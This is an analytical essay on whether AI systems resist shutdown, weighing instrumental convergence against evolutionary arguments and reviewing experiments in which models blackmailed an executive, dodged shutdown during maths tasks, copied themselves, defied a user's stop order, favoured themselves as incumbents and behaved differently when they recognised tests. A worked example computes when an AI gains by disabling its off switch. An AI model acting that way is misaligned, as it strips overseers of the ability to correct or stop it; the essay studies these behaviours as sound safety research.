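Someone who wants to predict whether a model will pursue high scores should therefore ask whether its training rewarded exploits, and how the developers described them. Evidence that training rewarded exploits raises the odds considerably, at least for tasks like those in training. Also learning that dopamine neurons carry a TD error should hardly change the odds, because the similarity to the brain holds equally for models that cheat and models that don't. It would also hold for both of MacDiarmid's versions, just as a food pellet teaches a rat to press a lever whether or not the experimenter has told it that pressing is allowed.

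## The claim that AI lacks a survival instinct because it did not evolve

The arguments about representations, emotions and dopamine all begin with something that brains and AI systems share. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun begin with a difference, which is that natural selection shaped brains but not AI systems. One can set out their 2019 essay in Scientific American as three premises and a conclusion:

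1. Intelligence supplies the means of reaching goals, but not the goals.
2. The drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems will lack these drives, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. In their view, people think otherwise because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. They suggest we might not make this mistake if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador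 and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence.

These animals are good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to dominance, because intelligent animals differ so much in how far they seek it. But a female elephant with no interest in rank will still flee from a fire, and so will an orangutan. Every animal in the comparison has a survival drive, so the comparison cannot show that intelligence can exist without one.

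### What the difference licenses

If a system has no history of natural selection, that is evidence against its having a survival drive. Animals that did not try to stay alive left fewer descendants, so natural selection produces survival drives, and a history of it is a reliable sign of them.

Suppose explorers find 100 kinds of moving thing on another planet. Fifty evolved there, and 49 of those have a survival drive. Someone built the other 50, and five of those have one. A kind picked at random has a 54% chance of having the drive, but if we learn that someone built it, the chance falls to 10%. A difference from animals can therefore be strong evidence against a survival drive. But the result depends on how many built things acquired the drive in some other way, here five, and we cannot infer that number from the lack of natural selection.

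Premise 2 therefore has to mean that survival drives come *only* from natural selection, which is too strong, because a designer could build one in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions another route in *The Superintelligent Will*. A digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail might inherit that person's motives, even though the copy itself did not evolve. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from text by people who want to live, so they could inherit a survival drive in some weaker way.

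### Staying on as a means

The best-known objection to Zador and LeCun predates their essay and does not assume a built-in survival drive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It would resist being turned off even if nobody had given it a fear of death, because it could not play chess while off. Omohundro said he did not care whether such a system was built from neural networks or theorem provers, so his argument does not depend on the brain analogy.

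Bostrom named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, provided the final goal extends some way into the future. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", since people don't have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps with most of their other goals.

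Bostrom agrees with much of what Zador and LeCun later wrote. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is a version of premise 1. He also says that an artificial mind need not care for its own sake about food, injury or reproduction. Instrumental convergence therefore does not refute premises 1 and 3, or even the conclusion if "drive" means an instinct. But Zador and LeCun also claim that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. That follows only if premise 2 covers every motive for survival or power, including instrumental ones, and premise 2 is false if it is read that broadly.

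### A worked example

Suppose an AI system scans books in an archive, and its only goal is to get as many scanned as possible. It scans 10 books a day and has 30 days of work left. There is a 20% chance that the operator will switch it off for good before it starts. It could prevent this by spending the first day disabling the off switch.

If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 300 = 240 scanned books. If it disables the switch, it loses a day and scans 290. It therefore does better by its own goal if it disables the switch. In general, where p is the chance of shutdown, r the number of books per day, N the number of days left and c the cost of blocking in books, blocking is better when

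prN > c

Here prN is 60 and c is 10. The result changes if we alter the assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | Expected books if it leaves the switch alone | Expected books if it blocks the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 240 | 290 | Block |
| Only four days of work left | 32 | 30 | Leave |
| Another machine would take over at once | 300 | 290 | Leave |
| The system does not foresee a shutdown | 300 | 290 | Leave |
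| 20% chance that the operator notices the attempt and switches it off at once | 240 | 232 | Leave |

With these numbers, the system has a reason to interfere only if it has more than five days of work ahead. Discounting the future has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. If the work never ended but each day's books counted half as much as the previous day's, all future work would be worth 20 books. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 16 books, and interfering would be worth 10.

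The goal must also be about outcomes in the world. Suppose the system's goal is instead never to run for a day without scanning. Disabling the switch would cause one such day and an early shutdown would cause none, so the system has a reason to leave the switch alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the comparison as an inequality between the value of a policy that keeps the system running and the value of one that accepts interruption. It adds that a preference for continuing is not enough for resistance, because the system must also have an available action that affects the interruption. Our archive system has such an action only because we put the switch within its reach in the example.

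### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, several AI researchers argued with him and Zador in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, described a simple mathematical model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will press the button however small the chance of interference, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power. He is right about his model, but "however small" holds only because pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward. With c = 0, any positive value of prN is enough to make the agent press it, even over a horizon of one cup of coffee.

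LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. That is correct if the agent can finish its goal and know that it has. But Bostrom had already pointed out that an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it really had made 32, if it had nothing more useful to do.

LeCun mainly replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the archive example, a penalty of 100 books for touching the switch would reduce the value of blocking it from 290 to 190, so the system would leave the switch alone. But the same penalty would be too small with 300 days of work left, when the expected total is 2,400 books if the system does nothing and 2,890, after the penalty, if it blocks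 the switch.

He added that people could change the objective when problems appeared, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell took the same example as proof that competent companies do deploy the wrong objective. Correcting an agent later may also be difficult because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if nobody changes them. By Bostrom's reasoning, it may therefore have the same motive to resist correction as to resist shutdown.

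Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor strategy because they would retaliate. This can be true, as in the last row of the table, where a modest risk of discovery removes the advantage of blocking. Deterrence is weaker when the agent is likely to be shut down anyway. If the chance of shutdown is 90%, leaving the switch alone yields only 30 expected books, while an attempt to block it with an 80% chance of discovery yields 58. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch, an example that supports Russell's position on survival. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

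LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. It is odd for him to rely on this comparison, since he thinks AI should not be judged by animals. The argument is also weak, because orangutans are solitary and may gain little from dominance, or may not foresee the gain.

His observation that AI systems of the time lacked autonomy was a better argument. Developers trained them in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the training objective. This resembles Turner's point that a trained policy need not want reward. Companies have since released agents that plan and act over many steps, so we can no longer say that AI systems lack autonomy. These agents may still pursue something other than their training objective, however.

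Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell might not. By then the argument was about engineering rather than evolution. LeCun's replies give reasons to think that people can prevent a machine from protecting itself, but they don't show that a machine that did not evolve would have no reason to protect itself.

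### From a useful goal to a likely one

A goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The archive system blocks the switch partly because it cares only about scanned books.

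A shutdown request can also change what an agent believes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that a person's request that a system stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. If the archive system also cared about the books, and operators usually switched scanners off for tearing pages, the request would give it a reason to stop. But this works only if the system cares about the harm, and getting AI systems to care about the right things is the problem LeCun and Russell disagreed about.

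Thorstad also examines a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that minds disobeying people violates that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it.

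In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that trained agents will probably have goals that favour staying on. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Some of these functions may make shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping such a function's reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to means shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. With nine such states, at most about one in ten of the reward functions related by these swaps will favour shutdown.

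The mathematics is sound, but Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because there were none in its training. Similarly, a model that has learned to accept shutdown in many settings will probably accept it in a new one. This is a good objection to counting reward functions, but it doesn't show what any particular model has learned. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives agents randomly selected desires and finds more modest effects. The agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. Instrumental convergence is best understood as a tendency whose strength depends on the agent's other goals.

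### Whether selection acts on AI systems

Another reply is that premise 3 is false. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems are already subject to natural selection and that this will make them selfish and eager to dominate. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* and reject most of it. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI models differ from one another, companies keep the successful ones, and new models take much from old ones, so premise 3 is false by this definition.

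Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these minimal conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people may not live to breed. The traits that selection favours depend on who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures because those that look after themselves leave more offspring. Developers decide which AI systems to copy and release, and they have reason to discard a model that resists its users.

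Suppose one model in 100 tends to resist shutdown. If developers discard half of the models that resist in each generation and none of the others, only about one in 3,200 will resist after five generations. If models instead copy themselves without supervision, and those that resist leave 10% more copies per generation, the models that resist will be a majority after 50 generations. Both processes satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

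Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that human control does not guarantee safety. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies toward deceptive and power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer, because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its designers do not fully understand how it works. But breeders who knew nothing about DNA still changed their animals in the ways they wanted, because they could see whether a dog bit people.

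An AI system may be better than a dog at hiding what it would do. One that understood how developers choose models could behave well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an agent that is not selfish could also hide its intentions to protect an ordinary goal, such as scanning books. Their reply therefore does not answer Bostrom, and they say their paper does not cover instrumental convergence.

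They do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, selection could favour those that resist being switched off, and premise 3 would be false in a way that matters to the argument. When people control how the systems reproduce, premise 3 is false only under a definition too broad to predict selfishness.

Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine* that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the self-preservation instinct from sheep and cattle, which still kick and bleat in distress. Breeders started with animals that already had the instinct. AI developers do not start with an evolved animal, which favours Zador and LeCun's argument, but pretraining on human text may also give models a self-preservation tendency for developers to remove.

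### Boudry's case against a robot's fear of death

In a separate 2026 essay on instrumental convergence, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Maarten Boudry argues that people project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines. He opens with the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew and pleads for its life as the last astronaut disconnects it. Animals, he argues, have persistent goals that apply in almost every situation, and most of those goals require staying alive. A chess program's "goal" of winning is confined to a single game, or even a single move, and the program will not resist if you switch it off just before it delivers checkmate.

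Omohundro and Boudry both use chess as an example, but they make opposite predictions because they have different machines in mind. Omohundro's robot wants to play chess in the future and knows that it has an off switch. Boudry's example is an ordinary chess program, which models only the board, so it belongs in the table's row for systems that do not foresee a shutdown. Making it better at chess would not change that. Boudry is therefore right that intelligence, at least of this narrow kind, does not bring self-preservation with it. But his example does not show whether an agent that reads its operator's emails and plans a month's work would try to preserve itself.

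For more capable systems, Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. Such goals would remove the outcome condition that the archive example depended on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have taken a first step toward something similar, in work that Thorstad describes. They trained small agents that collect coins on a grid and can make the game last longer by pressing a button. The agents became nearly indifferent to how long the game lasted, but still collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins they could have collected in a longer game.

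Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero. In the archive example, this works when the chance of shutdown is 20%, because resisting would lose the system the 240 books it could otherwise expect. But if shutdown is certain, leaving the switch alone is also worth zero, so the system has no reason to prefer it unless the rule sets the reward for resisting below zero.

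Developers train a language model rather than writing its goals into it as rules. Boudry's proposal describes what a well-designed system *should* want, so it is evidence about real systems only to the extent that training produces what the designers intended. His statement that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong, since some have acted to avoid it in experiments.

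Boudry argues that in one such case, Claude resorted to blackmail because it was continuing a story full of hints about blackmail. He grants that a system that can play a scheming character is still unsafe if it has access to your email and bank account. If he is right about the cause, the behaviour came neither from natural selection nor from reasoning about what would serve a long-term goal.

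## Tests in which models act to avoid being shut down

By 2025, researchers could give a language model control of a mailbox or a set of files and watch how it responded when it learned that someone planned to shut it down. Some models resisted. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story when it resisted, but there are at least three other explanations: the model may have a survival drive, it may have reasoned that it had to keep running to reach some goal, or it may have misread its instructions. These explanations predict different behaviour when researchers change the model's goal, the wording of its instructions or what it stands to lose.

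### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known test is much like the one in the experiments with Claude's "desperate" vector. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI agent that handles a fictional company's email. In the main version, Alex's instructions give it the primary goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company now prefers a global outlook and that an executive called Kyle is about to replace Alex with a model that shares this outlook. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him, though nobody tells it to.

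Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other models rarely did, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt, but it did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

The scenario behind these figures left Alex almost no other way to succeed. The emails implied that employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time. The researchers wanted any misconduct to take one form that they could count, and they noted that the models preferred ethical methods when these were available. The 96% rate therefore does not estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would have blackmailed anyone in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

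The researchers also separated the threat of replacement from the conflict over goals. They removed the threat by adding emails that clearly said Alex would stay, and removed the conflict by giving Alex no particular goal and describing the new model as a better performer with the same priorities. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model misbehaved. When there was no threat of replacement, a conflict over goals was still enough to make some models act against the company, which a survival drive cannot explain.

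Most models still resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of being shut down and replaced. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the description of the new model or simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this behavior came from an inherent desire to survive, how much from poor reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion of the setup.

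### A shutdown notice during a maths test

In the other well-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

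Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in the runs in which the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The figure dropped to 2% when they told it that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

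Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models could not tell which instruction came first. They built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. It often wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With no advance instruction about shutdown, it went straight ahead and let the shutdown happen in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it beforehand to comply, it did so in 84%. When they made clear that this took precedence over the maths and told it what complying involved, it did so in all 1,000. (Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, since even a look around the files counted as a failure to comply.)

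The same clear instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and a related OpenAI model, o4-mini. The DeepMind team then told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and all three still complied every time. In the last version, the team went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown notice after the model had handed in its answers, and all three again complied every time.

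Thorstad concludes that the maths test is weak evidence that models resist when the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that it was a single task, that resisting did no real harm, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were told to comply. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so nobody has shown that its resistance had the same cause. However, its resistance fell to 2% under the strongest wording, which suggests that the cause was probably the same.

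### Newer models

The 2025 blackmail rates no longer apply to newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had used blackmail in this test.

Anthropic trained the earliest of these models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built like the test, so their record is less impressive than it looks. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped using blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The later models' scores are better evidence of a general change because those models were not trained on similar scenarios.

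The models may also recognise the test. Haiku 4.5 said that it was in a test so often that Anthropic did not trust its blackmail results to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic therefore left the full results out of the system card, its published account of how it tested the model (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025).

The problem of models recognizing tests has grown. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly complains that the card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. In the 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less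 when it said that it was in a test, so a misbehavior rate of zero today could come partly from better values and partly from better detection of tests.

A clean record on blackmail does not rule out other kinds of misconduct. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports that newer models from several developers acted against their users in other staged scenarios. In one, GPT-5.5 was working on a company founder's laptop when it discovered that he was misleading his investors. It warned them while he was away, although he had told it to stop taking actions. The researchers deliberately searched for such failures, so the frequency in their tests is weak evidence of how often they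 happen in ordinary use. But the case is a useful comparison with the blackmail because GPT-5.5's survival was not in question when it defied its user.

### Hinton's explanation and Gefter's objection

In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot had learned another version was going to replace it and had copied itself to the new server. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The science writer Amanda Gefter looked into the story for the Quanta Magazine article *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) and asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct. He replied with his argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will derive survival as a subgoal from the goals we give it.

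Hinton's explanation contradicts his slogan, because if the explanation is right, AI systems do not want to survive like we do. A subgoal lapses when the goal it serves is achieved or abandoned. People's desire to live does not usually depend on having work to finish, and someone who retired years ago still jumps out of the way of a bus.

The explanation also has no need of the brain analogy, since a planning program with no neurons in it, real or artificial, could derive the same subgoal. The words "like we do" invite the audience to add everything else that goes with the human wish to live, such as fear, and persistence when there is nothing left to do. Hinton's argument supplies none of that. (His proposal to give AI maternal instincts is a different matter, since it would put a drive in on purpose.)

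Gefter objects that the chatbot did not care about being shut down until a person told it to care. She traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had told the chatbot that its goal was to advance renewable energy, that it should achieve this goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. A company email then said that the chatbot was being shut down because the company had lost interest in renewable energy. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself.

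She is right that such a test cannot show that the model already had a wish to survive. But Hinton's explanation starts from a goal that people supply, so showing that people supplied one does not refute it. Her better objection is that the email contained most of the reasoning. When a model acts on a means somebody has just described to it, that does not show it would have worked out the means by itself.

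Gefter's objection is weaker against Anthropic's experiments, which she does not examine in detail. Most models in those experiments used blackmail even when they had no assigned goal to protect. The scenario still contained a secret affair, a deadline and an executive whom nobody could persuade. These details give good reason to suspect that the models were imitating stories rather than acting on a motive, but they don't justify her broader conclusion that today's AI systems show no evidence of having developed goals of their own.

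Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks we see a survival instinct in chatbots because they use language so well. Nobody worries that Sora, which generates videos, will try to prevent its own shutdown. But Sora could not do so in any case, because it makes the video and stops, whereas Alex reads about its replacement and can send emails. The comparison does show that a neural network need not resist shutdown, which we could not have concluded from the brain analogy alone.

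The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that an AI system would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that would fall apart unless the system kept maintaining it. What a chatbot says has no effect on whether the chatbot holds together. Gefter concludes that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal and cannot be a subgoal. But the lack of such a body is evidence only against a survival drive like an animal's, not against self-preservation as a subgoal.

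### What the four explanations predict

| Explanation | If the goal is finished or absent | If the wording changes | If the model has more to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | Resistance continues | A clear order to accept shutdown works only if obedience is stronger than the drive | Resistance rises, especially if the model faces deletion |
| Derived instrumental goal | Resistance stops | Resistance falls if accepting shutdown becomes part of what the model is trying to do | Little change, unless more of the goal is at risk |
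| Imitation of characters in human text | Resistance continues if the scene still suggests it | Names, roles and hints of drama make a large difference | Resistance rises if the scene becomes more dramatic |
| Misread instructions | Resistance stops, because nothing conflicts | A clear order of priority ends it | No change once the instructions are clear |

In the last version of the maths test, the models had already handed in their answers, so staying on served no purpose, and they always accepted shutdown. We would expect this if their earlier resistance came from a derived goal or misread instructions, but not if it came from a strong drive to stay on. Imitation is also compatible with the result, since a finished quiz offers little drama to imitate.

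The blackmail test is evidence against a derived goal, because most models still resorted to blackmail after the researchers removed the goal they had been given. A derived goal could explain this if the models had a standing goal of their own, such as being useful to the company. Post-training does encourage helpfulness, and some models reasoned this way. But a better model with the same priorities would have been more useful to the company, so a model that cared only about usefulness should have welcomed its replacement. A drive or imitation explains the behaviour more easily.

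*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation more directly. A model recommends whether to keep the current system or adopt a new one, first in the role of the current system and then in the role of the candidate. An impartial model would give the same recommendation both times. Models tended to favor whichever system they were playing, especially when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. As the current system, they invented risks of switching that they dismissed as the candidate.

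No assigned goal explains this double standard, and the real costs of switching don't either, because they are the same whichever role the model has. The double standard looks like a wish to survive, but it also looks like what people do when they speak for one side, as when an incumbent and a challenger describe the same election. A model could have learned this habit from human text without wanting anything for itself. A test in which the model advises on two *other* systems, after being asked to speak for one of them, would help separate these explanations.

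The effect of wording best fits the explanation that the models misread their instructions. Telling o3 and GPT-5 to accept shutdown almost ended their resistance, and clearer wording ended it in Gemini. But this is not evidence against a derived goal, where the model avoids shutdown in order to finish its task. A model that is trying to finish the maths because someone asked it to has a reason to avoid shutdown, and it loses that reason when it learns that accepting shutdown matters more to the same person. In the same run, a model can put the maths first because its instructions are ambiguous and then resist shutdown so that it can finish.

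Misread instructions are a poor explanation for the blackmail test results, because models often disobeyed direct commands to avoid this kind of behaviour. The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning that suggests they also knew what they were doing. In one example, a model acknowledges that using the affair could count as blackmail, then goes ahead because its shutdown would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. This closely matches the subgoal Hinton describes. The evidence is limited, though, because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its choice, and the same reasoning would fit a model imitating a scheming computer from a novel.

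The best evidence for imitation comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Neither a survival drive nor an instrumental goal would depend on the name. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories, many of which are science fiction. Alternatively, the name "Claude" may bring out a well-behaved character that restrains the model, whatever its motive for misbehaving. The effect therefore favours imitation, but not overwhelmingly.

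Researchers also tried to change what the model expects of AI characters by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests had a much smaller effect, reducing misconduct across three tests from 22% to 15%.

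Good examples might work by restraining a drive or by replacing a bad script, so their success does not prove which one caused the behavior. Still, how easily the behavior can be corrected is informative. In another experiment, the team trained the model to give thoughtful advice to *users* who faced ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios in which the AI itself faced the temptation. One would not expect training in giving advice to remove a deep survival drive.

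Anthropic also considered whether its rewards had taught Claude to blackmail. When the team repeated a smaller version of post-training, misconduct fell slightly. Post-training had evidently failed to remove an existing tendency, which again suggests that it came from pretraining on text.

If the models had a strong survival drive, the threat of being wiped and replaced should have brought it out. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. If a drive made it resist in 1% of such runs, the chance of seeing no resistance would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 37%. So the result practically rules out a drive that often overrides clear instructions in this setting, but is little evidence against a weak one. This inference also assumes that Gemini believed the threat, which its reasoning in the earlier runs gives some grounds to doubt.

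In the blackmail test, Claude misbehaved more when it said that the situation was real. A drive or a derived goal would explain this, since only a real shutdown would have consequences for the model. The result is some evidence against the idea that Claude used blackmail because it knew the scenario was fictional. But a model can play a character without deciding whether the scene is fictional, and a model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to judge it.

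Models have also acted to keep other models from being shut down, according to Fortune's (2026) report on University of California research. A drive for self-preservation would not produce this behavior, nor would a model's other goals unless they depended on the other model. The researchers suggested that models may have learned the pattern from human writing, which is full of people who protect friends and even strangers. They also suggested that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, which would be a want, but not a want to survive.

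In the maths test, a derived goal and unclear instructions together explain nearly all of the behaviour. In the blackmail test, imitation explains the most, and instrumental reasoning probably contributed when the model had a goal to defend. A survival drive is the weakest of the four explanations, although the runs with no assigned goal do not rule it out. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also rejects an animal-like drive and calls the behaviour a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, but that does not fully explain the runs with no assigned goal.

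Overall, the evidence is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether the results would carry over to real use. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the risk is small. None of the studies earned a high grade for carrying over to real use, and all tested models from mid-2025 or earlier.

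## Evolution and childhood as rival models of AI training

Tests on today's models are weak evidence about what more capable ones will want. Pessimists and optimists about AI therefore also look to humans for evidence, because human intelligence is general and we partly know its history. Pessimists compare training an AI to the evolution of our species, while optimists compare it to one person's learning between birth and adulthood.

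### The pessimists' comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The relevant chapter is Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Natural selection favours genes that get copied. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies an organism passes on itself and those it helps its relatives pass on. Yet after millions of years of selection for fitness, people want ice cream, use contraception and don't care much about spreading their genes.

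In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares uses a thought experiment to argue that humans don't maximize genetic fitness. Someone offers to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you wanted genetic fitness, this would be about the best offer you could get, but most people would find it abhorrent.

AI developers train networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce wants as far from the developers' intentions as a taste for ice cream is from genetic fitness. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). A character in the fictional dialogue *The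 Standard Analogy* says pessimists keep returning to evolution because it is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence".

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between evolution and AI training make matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each storing 2 bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Natural selection had to build a brain from this small amount of information, so it favoured compact solutions. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes for really caring about one's friends were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, and the weights can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so training could produce an AI that makes friendly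 conversation without caring about the people it talks to.

*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a similar account of empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and their brains were much alike, so they could do it by imagining being the other person. They felt some of the pain they imagined, which is why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about people from scratch.

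Yudkowsky and Soares offer this account of empathy as a guess, and it fits language models badly. Pretraining first gives a model representations of people, and post-training then builds the assistant out of them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for the speaker, whether user or assistant. Claude therefore has some of the shared machinery that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would lack, although it developed in the opposite order to the one they describe. This doesn't show that the model cares about the user, since a torturer also understands pain, but it weakens one reason for thinking that it couldn't.

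### The optimists' comparison

Quintin Pope objected in 2022 that evolution did not shape human values directly. It shaped genes, the genes build a brain with innate rewards and a way of learning, and the brain then learns its values from experience. If we already know how a person's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has lived through, the evolutionary history tells us nothing more about that person's values:

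P(values | learning, rewards, experience, evolution) = P(values | learning, rewards, experience)

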